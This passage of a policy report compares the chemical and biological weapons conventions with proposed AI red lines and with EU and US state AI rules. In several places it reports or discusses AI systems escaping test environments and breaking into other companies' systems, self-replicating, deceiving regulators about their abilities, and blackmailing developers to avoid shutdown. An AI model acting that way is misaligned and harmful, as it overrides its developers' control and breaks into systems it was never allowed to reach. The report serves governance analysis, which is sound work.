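The biological convention relies on a general clause with no schedules. The clause covers a virus designed next year as fully as it covers anthrax. But it gives less guidance on borderline cases than the chemical criterion, because quantity is weaker evidence of purpose in biology. A laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, and a single vial can seed a much larger batch within days. The same fermenters can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and some defensive research looks much like the early stages of an offensive programme.

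The convention has no inspectors and no organisation to run it. Its secretariat, the four-person BWC Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, describes its work in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Since a 1986 agreement, members are supposed to exchange reports each year on matters such as high-security laboratories, vaccine plants, disease outbreaks and past weapons programmes, but nobody is responsible for checking that the reports are true. As of September 2025, when the treaty had 189 members, the most reports submitted in a single year was 113.

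A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. The Council has never opened such an investigation. Russia complained in 2022 about laboratories in Ukraine that received American support, and the Council voted down its proposal for an inquiry.

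### Violations of the biological ban

The worst known violation was by the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents. It ratified the convention in 1975 and then expanded an enormous offensive programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a civilian organisation that also did ordinary pharmaceutical work. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had strong suspicions but little proof until a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia says the programme has ended, but the Arms Control Association notes that the United States continues to raise concerns.

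Iraq had a biological weapons programme in the 1980s, when it had signed but not ratified the Biological Weapons Convention. UN inspectors uncovered the programme after the country's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, under terms that the Security Council had imposed on Iraq. The convention played little part in the discovery.

The Biological Weapons Convention never required members to submit their stockpiles to inspection, so no one can give a figure for biological weapons destroyed that is comparable to the chemical total. Eight states were not parties to the treaty in August 2025, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Israel has not signed it, and Egypt and Syria have signed but not ratified it.

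The overall record is better than these cases suggest. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings since 2006, argues in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons became less widespread than many people feared, and that the convention played a major part. He may be right, but the convention's effect is hard to separate from that of the weapons' limited military usefulness. And without inspections, the lack of known biological weapons programmes is weaker evidence that none exist than it would be for chemical weapons.

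### Verification talks from 2001 to 2026

Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and could expose secrets of its biodefence programme and biotechnology companies. The talks collapsed, and verification stayed off the formal agenda for two decades.

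In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group on strengthening the convention. Its seven topics include verification, and its mandate allows it to consider legally binding measures. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. At its August 2026 session, the chair said that recent reports of AI systems designing new viruses showed why the work was urgent. By the end of the session, negotiators had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of a draft report, according to CBW Events.

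The remaining text included some of the hardest points. The United States raised questions about the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification, and Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft in earlier sessions. In a November 2025 policy paper quoted by CBW Events (2025), China had called for a binding protocol with effective verification. States also disagree about export controls, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation. Some want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that could contribute to weapons.

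The working group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, and a review conference follows in 2027. Even full agreement would not produce inspectors soon, because the draft proposes a further working group on compliance and verification, as CBW Events (2025) reported in December 2025. Members are still negotiating what talks on verification should cover, 51 years after the ban took effect.

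### Physical materials and copyable files

The case for using these treaties as a model for AI rests on several similarities, some weaker than others. Chemical disarmament depended on physical objects. Inspectors could count rockets and watch them burn, and the destruction was permanent. A trained AI model is a file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy quickly and cheaply, so deleting one copy does not show that no others remain.

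Biological agents are a closer match, since they also multiply from a tiny sample. The biological treaty shows that states can agree to ban such agents, but it has no verification system, and a founding member ran a vast secret weapons programme for more than a decade while bound by it.

Training the most capable AI models takes very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Like chemical plants, these facilities are expensive and hard to hide, so a regulator might be able to check them. The comparison with chemical weapons fails for destruction, because no government can collect the copies of a dangerous model that a company has already published for anyone to download. The cost of training a model to a given level of ability also tends to fall over time, a problem no chemical regulator faced on the same scale. An AI ban modelled on the chemical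 treaty would therefore have to come before the capability spread, whereas the treaty could deal with tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons that already existed.

### State arsenals and company products

The treaties were written for governments that owned weapons, while private companies build most of the leading AI models and sell access to them. Both treaties narrow this difference by requiring members to prohibit the banned activities by anyone within their territory. India's chemical weapons statute, which Indian Kanoon reproduces, copies the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon almost word for word, so the general purpose criterion applies there to companies and individuals. The OPCW also plans for threats from non-state actors, and its *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* warns that terrorist groups or lone individuals could make chemical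 weapons in small laboratories or even at home.

The thousands of industrial inspections show that private companies can accept international checks on their plants. But the treaty had little effect on their business. Plastics manufacturers did not want to sell nerve gas, and they could comply by filing declarations and admitting inspectors. An AI company's main product may have the prohibited capability, so a ban could force the company to withdraw that product. Checks on AI developers could also threaten trade secrets, a concern that contributed to the failure of the biological protocol. The chemical treaty has an annex on protecting confidential information, so this problem may be solvable.

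The treaties have one advantage over the AI Act because they cover the military, which the Act exempts. The biological convention, for example, would apply to a weapon that a defence laboratory made with the help of AI. If AI rules copied the Act's exemption, they would leave out the kind of actor responsible for the largest violations of both treaties.

### Weapons with no lawful use

The chemical treaty covers not only finished weapons but also phosgene, chlorine and other chemicals that modern industry uses. It bans using these chemicals as weapons and leaves them available for everything else. In principle a law could treat AI models the same way, so the comparison can hold even though a general-purpose model, unlike a nerve-gas shell, has thousands of legitimate uses.

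The test of types and quantities is hard to apply to AI models. An inspector who finds twenty tonnes of phosgene in artillery shells can infer a good deal about its purpose. A model file has no comparable quantity, and its size is the same whatever the user intends.

Regulators could look for other evidence, such as the type of model and who has access to it. A system trained on laboratory data about making viruses more contagious might need more explanation than a chatbot trained on general text. Access might partly fill the role that quantity has for chemicals. If a biosecurity laboratory gives ten vetted researchers a powerful virus-design model, its arrangements fit its stated purpose, unlike those of a company that offers the same model to anonymous users. An AI version of the criterion could then prohibit anyone from holding or supplying a system able to give substantial help in making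 a pathogen, except for permitted purposes and with access and safeguards that fit those purposes. Such a rule would be close to a conditional ban, which applies only where adequate safeguards are missing.

A test based on the owner's purpose would also miss some cases of autonomous self-replication. Someone intends a chemical weapon to be a weapon, but an AI system might copy itself onto other computers without anyone having wanted it to. To cover such cases, the law would have to refer to the system's behaviour or ability, and neither treaty offers much of a model for that.

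### Low military value

States may have banned these weapons partly because the weapons had little military value for them. When President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the United States had nuclear weapons and doubted that germs, which are slow and unpredictable, would add much. Chemical weapons kill civilians effectively, but trained soldiers with masks and protective suits can often fight through an attack. If low value explains the treaties, they are weak evidence that states would give up a technology that could bring large military and economic advantages.

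The bans themselves probably helped lower the value of the weapons by making them shameful to own and difficult to integrate into ordinary military planning, but this cannot fully explain why governments comply. The Soviet Union valued biological weapons enough to cheat on a large scale, and Syria used chemical weapons while it was a party to the chemical treaty. Egypt has long linked its refusal to join that treaty to Israel's nuclear arsenal. Governments seem to keep the bans most reliably when they have other weapons or feel no need for chemical or biological ones.

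Whether states would accept a ban on an AI capability depends largely on how narrowly the ban is defined. No major power is likely to renounce advanced AI in general. But states have little to gain from a public chatbot that helps amateurs make a pathogen, since the disease could reach their own populations and their own weapons scientists would not need the chatbot. They have equally little to gain from systems that spread across the internet outside anyone's control. Some governments, however, already run covert influence campaigns and would find better tools for manipulation useful.

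The low value of an ability makes a ban easier to accept only if developers can remove the ability, or keep it from users, without losing the rest of the model. A state could destroy its sarin and keep its chemical industry. If the knowledge that makes a model useful for vaccine research also makes it useful for weapons, developers would lose far more by giving up the dangerous part.

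## Red lines proposed for AI

Scientists and campaigners have proposed international bans on AI capabilities and behaviours since March 2024. In September 2026 governments began to respond with joint declarations, in which they ask for testing, reporting and oversight but do not ban anything.

### The Beijing statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West. At the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines. The participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. The table paraphrases IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

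| Red line | What it rules out | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist | Capability |
| Power seeking | A system acting to "unduly increase its power and influence" | Behaviour |
| Assisting weapon development | A system substantially increasing anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violating the biological or chemical weapons convention | Behaviour, judged by its effect |
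| Cyberattacks | A system able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | Capability |
| Deception | A system able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | Capability |

Three of the five red lines depend on what a system is able to do, so a model could cross them without ever misbehaving. None of the five bans a particular use of AI. The red line on replication covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies, so it would apply to a model that designs its own successor.

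The red line on deception helps regulators enforce the other four. They find out whether a model can copy itself or attack a network mainly by testing it, and a test is of little use if the model can reliably hide the ability.

The red line on weapons is harder to classify as a ban on behaviour or on capability. A system increases someone's ability only when it helps them, so this line bans a behaviour, but a regulator who wanted to prevent that help would have to test for the capability first. The reference to the two conventions is also imprecise, because they bind states. The signatories presumably meant that a system must not help anyone do what the conventions forbid.

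The signatories wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computation or capability. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met common standards. Developers would have to use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems would not cross the red lines.

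On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the host organisation's account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Their enthusiasm did not commit China to anything.

The next dialogue, held in Venice in September 2024, dealt more with enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked states to prepare for AI emergencies, pay for research on independent verification and adopt a "Safety Assurance Framework". The framework would require developers to demonstrate that their systems would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. This requirement resembles licensing, since a company that met it would be free to go ahead.

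Another dialogue, held alongside the World AI Conference in July 2025, produced the "Shanghai Consensus". Its signatories again called for red lines, and for research on systems that are safe by design, as the newsletter AI Safety in China reported in *Special Edition*.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The largest campaign for red lines began on 22 September 2025, when the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly. Its organisers are the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society, and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Their *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

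More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. They include 15 Nobel Prize or Turing Award winners and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW. Some signatories work for the companies that the red lines would constrain, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The Chinese AI developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

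The organisers envisage a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent oversight body. National governments would license advanced systems and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could check compliance.

They give ten examples of possible red lines. Six concern uses:

- letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons
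- weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- AI systems that pass themselves off as human
- sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation aimed at children
- large-scale manipulation by systems more persuasive than human experts

The organisers class the other four as behaviours: the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure; help with weapons of mass destruction; self-replication or significant self-improvement without human authorisation; and systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them.

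The organisers define AI behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which conflates behaviour with capability. Their example on self-replication is a capability ban, because it prohibits developing or deploying systems "capable of" copying themselves without authorisation. The example on persuasion combines capability and use, so a model that out-argued every human expert would stay lawful until someone used it to manipulate large populations. The example on children includes compulsory impact assessments and continuous monitoring, which are graduated obligations.

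The campaign's examples differ from the Beijing wording in small ways that would matter in a treaty. The Beijing scientists required human approval and assistance for self-improvement, while the campaign's example requires only authorisation. A company that authorised a model to improve itself overnight with nobody involved might satisfy the campaign's wording but not the Beijing wording. On weapons, the Beijing line applies to systems that "substantially" increase someone's ability, while the campaign's example covers any system that facilitates weapons development. Read literally, that includes an AI system that teaches chemistry well.

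The campaign does not endorse any of these examples. Its organisers argue that scientists and diplomats must work out the definitions together, and that specialists should draft proposals in their own fields. They point to a March 2026 report in which the OPCW began listing ways to misuse AI for chemical weapons. Leaving the list open also made it easier for people with different concerns to sign, but a signature therefore doesn't commit anyone to a particular ban.

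In the six months after the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries, with diplomats, researchers from AI companies and civil society groups. They report that the same six domains came up independently at every workshop: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety.

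This is some evidence that people agree about which dangers matter most, though those who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to favour them already. It is much weaker evidence that they agree about where the lines should be. Even the domains vary somewhat. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) lists seven domains for the Athens Roundtable, one of the events. These include human rights and justice, and AI control of critical infrastructure, neither of which is a separate domain in the campaign's list of six.

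### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published a broader proposal to ban the development of superintelligence. The term means AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all intellectual work. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders, had signed the proposal by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

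The statement would prohibit development of a whole level of general ability, including systems that nobody had shown to be dangerous in any particular way. A company could not lift the prohibition by installing better safeguards, as it could with a conditional ban. Lifting it would require persuading scientists in general and the public, and the statement does not specify who would decide when that had happened.

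The demand for public consent is deliberate. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, executive director Anthony Aguirre complained that AI developers had never asked humanity whether it wanted superintelligence. A bill in the United States would ban superintelligence.

### Objections to the Global Call

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence criticised the campaign for leaving superintelligence out of its examples of red lines. One organiser replied that self-improvement would come first, so a red line on self-improvement would stop developers earlier. But AI companies already use AI to write code and run experiments, and a rule against fully autonomous self-improvement might achieve little if an employee approved whatever the system proposed. The campaign has not said how much human involvement would be enough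 to comply.

Other critics were disappointed that the call does not mention human extinction. The organisers considered including it but concluded that most of the former heads of state and organisations would then have refused to sign. They wrote instead about losing "meaningful human control", which would come before most of the worst outcomes and which policymakers found more concrete. This was a reasonable choice for a campaign that needed governments to listen, though it leaves out the most direct argument for a flat ban.

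Some critics found two of the examples too broad, pointing out that some ordinary optimisation programs work by copying and altering pieces of code, and that some industrial control systems are meant never to stop. Defenders answered that people can still switch such systems off and that the copies stay on the computers where their owners put them. A treaty would need to make that distinction, for example by covering only copies that run on computers the system obtained for itself.

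The campaign also cites the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can cooperate. Critics pointed to the Soviet programme that violated it. The organisers replied that they had asked for verification and enforcement because of this history.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, was the most senior UN official to take up the idea. On 7 September 2026 he asked the countries that host or supply AI development to agree on international red lines. He described an AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off, as "AI that is too powerful". *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that OpenAI had confirmed in July that one of its models broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI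 models.

Two weeks later a group of governments issued a joint statement, reproduced in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its first 22 signatories represented 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, and the European Commission. They made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with compulsory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
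- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The third request comes closest to a red line, but the only stated consequence of a model crossing such a threshold would be a meeting. The company could keep training and selling the model during the talks. A meeting could still be useful if governments had agreed beforehand what to do next, but the statement does not specify any next steps.

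Campaigners welcomed the statement and asked for further measures. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), by the Future of Life Institute's policy director, calls for binding, independent oversight and warns governments against shielding companies from liability. It also calls for investment in ways to verify what AI hardware is doing, so that the United States and China could one day check each other's compliance.

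### Limiting recursive self-improvement

On 24 September 2026, CeSIA, The Future Society and the nonprofit AI Safety Connect published a statement whose main demand is narrower than the Global Call's. *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". In recursive self-improvement, AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. Twenty-two organisations had signed the statement by 28 September.

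It argues that limiting AI self-improvement would also help with weapons, manipulation and all the other dangers, because governments need years to deal with them. AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and self-improvement would widen the gap.

AI companies have already set limits for themselves, but they also assess their own compliance. The signatories want governments to start from those limits and agree on a common threshold that outsiders verify. They also want an independent authority with power over the most capable systems, including those that companies use only internally. Auditors would choose their own tests and publish freely. Finally, the signatories want governments to be able to respond to a crisis together, if necessary by shutting systems down.

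This proposal is closer to a conditional ban than to an entry on a prohibited-practice list, because it would end once self-improvement was safe. Its weakness is that compliance would be hard to measure. Authorities can count how much computation a training run uses, but they have no obvious unit for how much of a company's research its AI systems do, and the company controls most of the evidence.

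### The Paris Call and the UN Secretary-General

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the next round on 9 November 2026. Six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security that day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). A later list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but drops the Japanese company Sakana AI.

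The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive evaluation results and share warnings about serious incidents. Policymakers also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable discretion.

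In one Paris promise, developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. This resembles a red line given as an example in the Global Call, which would prohibit systems that lack such a mechanism. But the promise covers only operations within the developer's control, so it would exclude the case where the ability to shut down a model would matter most, when the model has copied itself onto someone else's computers.

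CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion.

In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. On 23 November he urged countries to develop one within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Such a framework would not have to prohibit anything, and his deadline is almost a year after the campaign's.

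### The United States and China

President Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States would not join any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He promised to encourage the technology and "not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His position seems to rule out American support for the kind of treaty the campaign wants, at least while he is president.

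Chinese leaders have been more favourable to international rules. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a global governance framework with broad consensus as soon as possible. His statement appears in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), for which the American research institute looked for hopeful statements. China has also proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation, but *Special Edition* described the plans as vague. General support for governance does not show that China would accept inspectors in its AI companies.

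In 2024 the leaders of the United States and China agreed on one specific limit, that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in November 2026, and that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The nuclear agreement bans a use of AI, and neither side gave up much by accepting it, since neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war. They would give up more by limiting what their companies may build.

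Other countries could agree to an AI treaty without the United States and China. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the 1997 treaty banning landmines, which smaller states and campaigners achieved although the largest military powers stayed out. But each member of that treaty gives up its own mines, whereas an AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out the home countries of most leading developers.

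Members could still refuse to let prohibited models into their markets, much as the Beijing scientists suggested. If a ban required changes to the model, a company would have to change it for everyone, build a separate version or leave those markets. This gives a large group of countries some influence, though only over companies that want to sell there.

### National laws compared with the proposals

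Negotiators often build treaties on rules that many countries already have. Schwab and colleagues tested whether the 127 prohibitions they found in twenty jurisdictions could provide a basis for a treaty, and concluded that they mostly could not. One co-author works at The Future Society, so the study is not wholly independent of the campaign.

The campaign's six domains cover 43 percent of these prohibitions. Most of the bans in the EU, Brazil, the United Kingdom and Taiwan concern manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice. Only one of the 127 concerns CBRN weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capabilities. Eight of the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act, including the bans on face scraping and live facial recognition, fit none of the six domains on a strict reading. The largest body of binding AI prohibitions in the sample therefore overlaps little with what the campaign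 considers most urgent.

The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The study left out defence and national security law, where rules on autonomous weapons and some rules on CBRN weapons would be. Ordinary criminal law also forbids making biological weapons or breaking into computers, with or without AI. But the jurisdictions mostly lack a rule that stops developers from supplying models that could help people do these things.

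Several jurisdictions have rules about loss of control, but the rules take very different forms. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates forbid AI systems from autonomously hurting or deceiving people. The Australian state of New South Wales has an assessment framework for its own agencies that covers limits on self-replication and the ability to shut a system down in real time. India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commit not to proceed in certain circumstances. These rules don't share a threshold or a trigger, so a treaty could not simply combine them.

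Enforcement is also weak. Schwab and colleagues found that 56 percent of the prohibitions provide no way to detect a breach. Of the rest, only 14 percent name a monitor other than the regulated party. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 lack a detection mechanism, a higher share than among conditional bans. Schwab and colleagues explain that absolute bans mostly appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing, while conditional bans are usually part of regulatory systems that already have supervisors. A country that copied the strictest bans might therefore end up with weaker enforcement than if it had copied conditional ones.

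### The end-of-2026 deadline

Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. As of early December 2026, they have no international agreement on AI red lines, let alone one that is operational and enforced.

The organisers had also set out a more modest route on their website. By the end of 2026, either the UN General Assembly would begin work on a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would use a joint ministerial statement to launch talks on a binding treaty. The Call for Control and the Paris Call do neither. In late September, AI Safety Connect was still asking governments to open negotiations on thresholds and on an authority to verify them.

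Of the six domains, only autonomous weapons has a negotiation under way that resembles what the campaign wanted. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for these weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

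## Graduated obligations and bans that depend on safeguards

Without a treaty, domestic laws and company policies set the limits on dangerous AI capabilities. Most of these rules are graduated obligations, but a few are conditional bans, which forbid an activity unless adequate safeguards are in place.

Graduated obligations and conditional bans can require the same precautions, such as a test or filter. A company that skips one can be fined under a graduated obligation, but its product normally stays lawful, whereas a conditional ban makes the product unlawful until the precaution is in place. A conditional ban is still less strict than a licensing requirement, because the company assesses its own compliance and does not need permission first.

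### EU duties for the most capable models

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which a data centre performing 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second would reach in about twelve days. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission may disagree. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as posing systemic risk, for example because of its abilities or number of users.

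Providers of these models have four main duties on top of the documentation and copyright rules for all general-purpose models:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and intrusion

None of these duties forbids a capability. A model that could help a layperson make a pathogen may go on sale in the EU if its provider has assessed the danger and reduced it, and the Act sets no limit on how much danger may remain.

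The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Under the Act, those measures can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. The Commission can take a dangerous model off the market even if no list names its capability.

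### The Code of Practice

Most providers show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

The code's chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory must assess:

| Risk | What the code means by it |
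|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging |
| Loss of control | People becoming unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

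All three test cases appear here, with self-replication included under loss of control. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but they have more freedom to decide which ones to pursue.

For each risk, the signatory defines tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and states which tiers it would accept and with what safeguards. At least one tier must lie above what the model has already reached. A company might define a first biological tier as help that any textbook gives, a second as real help for trained biologists, and a third as enough help for a novice to succeed. It might accept the second tier only with filters and the third only for vetted laboratories. The signatory then tests the model, adds a margin for error and compares the result with its tiers.

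The company has promised not to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model if it finds any risk unacceptable, until further safeguards make that risk acceptable. This is a conditional ban within a system of graduated obligations, and its weakness is that the company writes the condition. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, object to leaving a provider as the only judge of whether a risk is acceptable. Martino Lena notes that providers also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices so that regulators can at least compare them.

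The code makes it easier to find out who took a decision. It requires signatories to assign four responsibilities for each systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). Signatories must also report serious incidents quickly, with a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which include a model copying its own files out of the company.

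The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that amended the AI Act, notes that codes of practice create no presumption of conformity, so signing one does not prove that a company has obeyed the law. The Commission could accept a company's use of tiers and still find that the company had left too much risk in place.

### Fines for duties and fines for bans

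The maximum fine for breaking the duties on general-purpose models is less than half the maximum for breaking Article 5. The last column of the table applies each rule to a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion. The table also includes two American state laws, described below.

| Rule | Maximum fine | For the example company |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 of the AI Act | €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, whichever is higher | €700 million |
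| AI Act duties on general-purpose models | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher | €300 million |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The European ranking of fines is odd if fines are supposed to reflect the size of the harm. A company that sells software for reading pupils' emotions risks more than twice the fine of one that ignores signs that its model can help start an epidemic. One argument for the difference is that a company can more easily tell whether it is selling a forbidden product than whether its risk assessment was good enough. But a fine of 3 percent for mishandling a possible catastrophe gives supporters of bans a reason to want these capabilities on the prohibited list.

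The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is much lower for small companies, because the lower of the fixed cap and the turnover-based cap applies to them, as Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €140,000 for a forbidden product, which might be less than the product earns.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

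The Commission's first known inquiries in this area concern loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month.

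Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such tests out of the Commission's reach. The Commission can reasonably reply that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk covers risks that arise from a model's development, so it would make little sense for the duty to begin only at release. A court may have to decide. If the lawyers are right, the EU's graduated obligations, like Article 5, do not cover accidents inside a laboratory.

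### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk, and report on each new model when they release it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

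Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that an AI system commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The definition resembles a list of dangerous capabilities, but the law uses it only to determine what companies must write about. A company that finds a catastrophic risk and describes it truthfully may still release the model, unless its own framework forbids it.

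SB 1047, an earlier California bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, went further. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in June 2025. That version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amendments removed the prohibition. The amended act resembles SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting incidents. It is due to take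 effect on 1 January 2027.

Both deleted clauses were conditional bans written as standards. A developer could have complied by adding safeguards until the remaining risk was reasonable, and a court would have decided afterwards whether it had done enough. Opponents complained that nobody could know in advance what "unreasonable" meant. Supporters could answer that negligence law has used the same kind of test for more than a century. But courts worked out what reasonable care means through thousands of cases about ordinary accidents, and no comparable body of cases exists for AI and pandemics.

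### Access before release in the United States

The federal government took a different approach in June 2026. An executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

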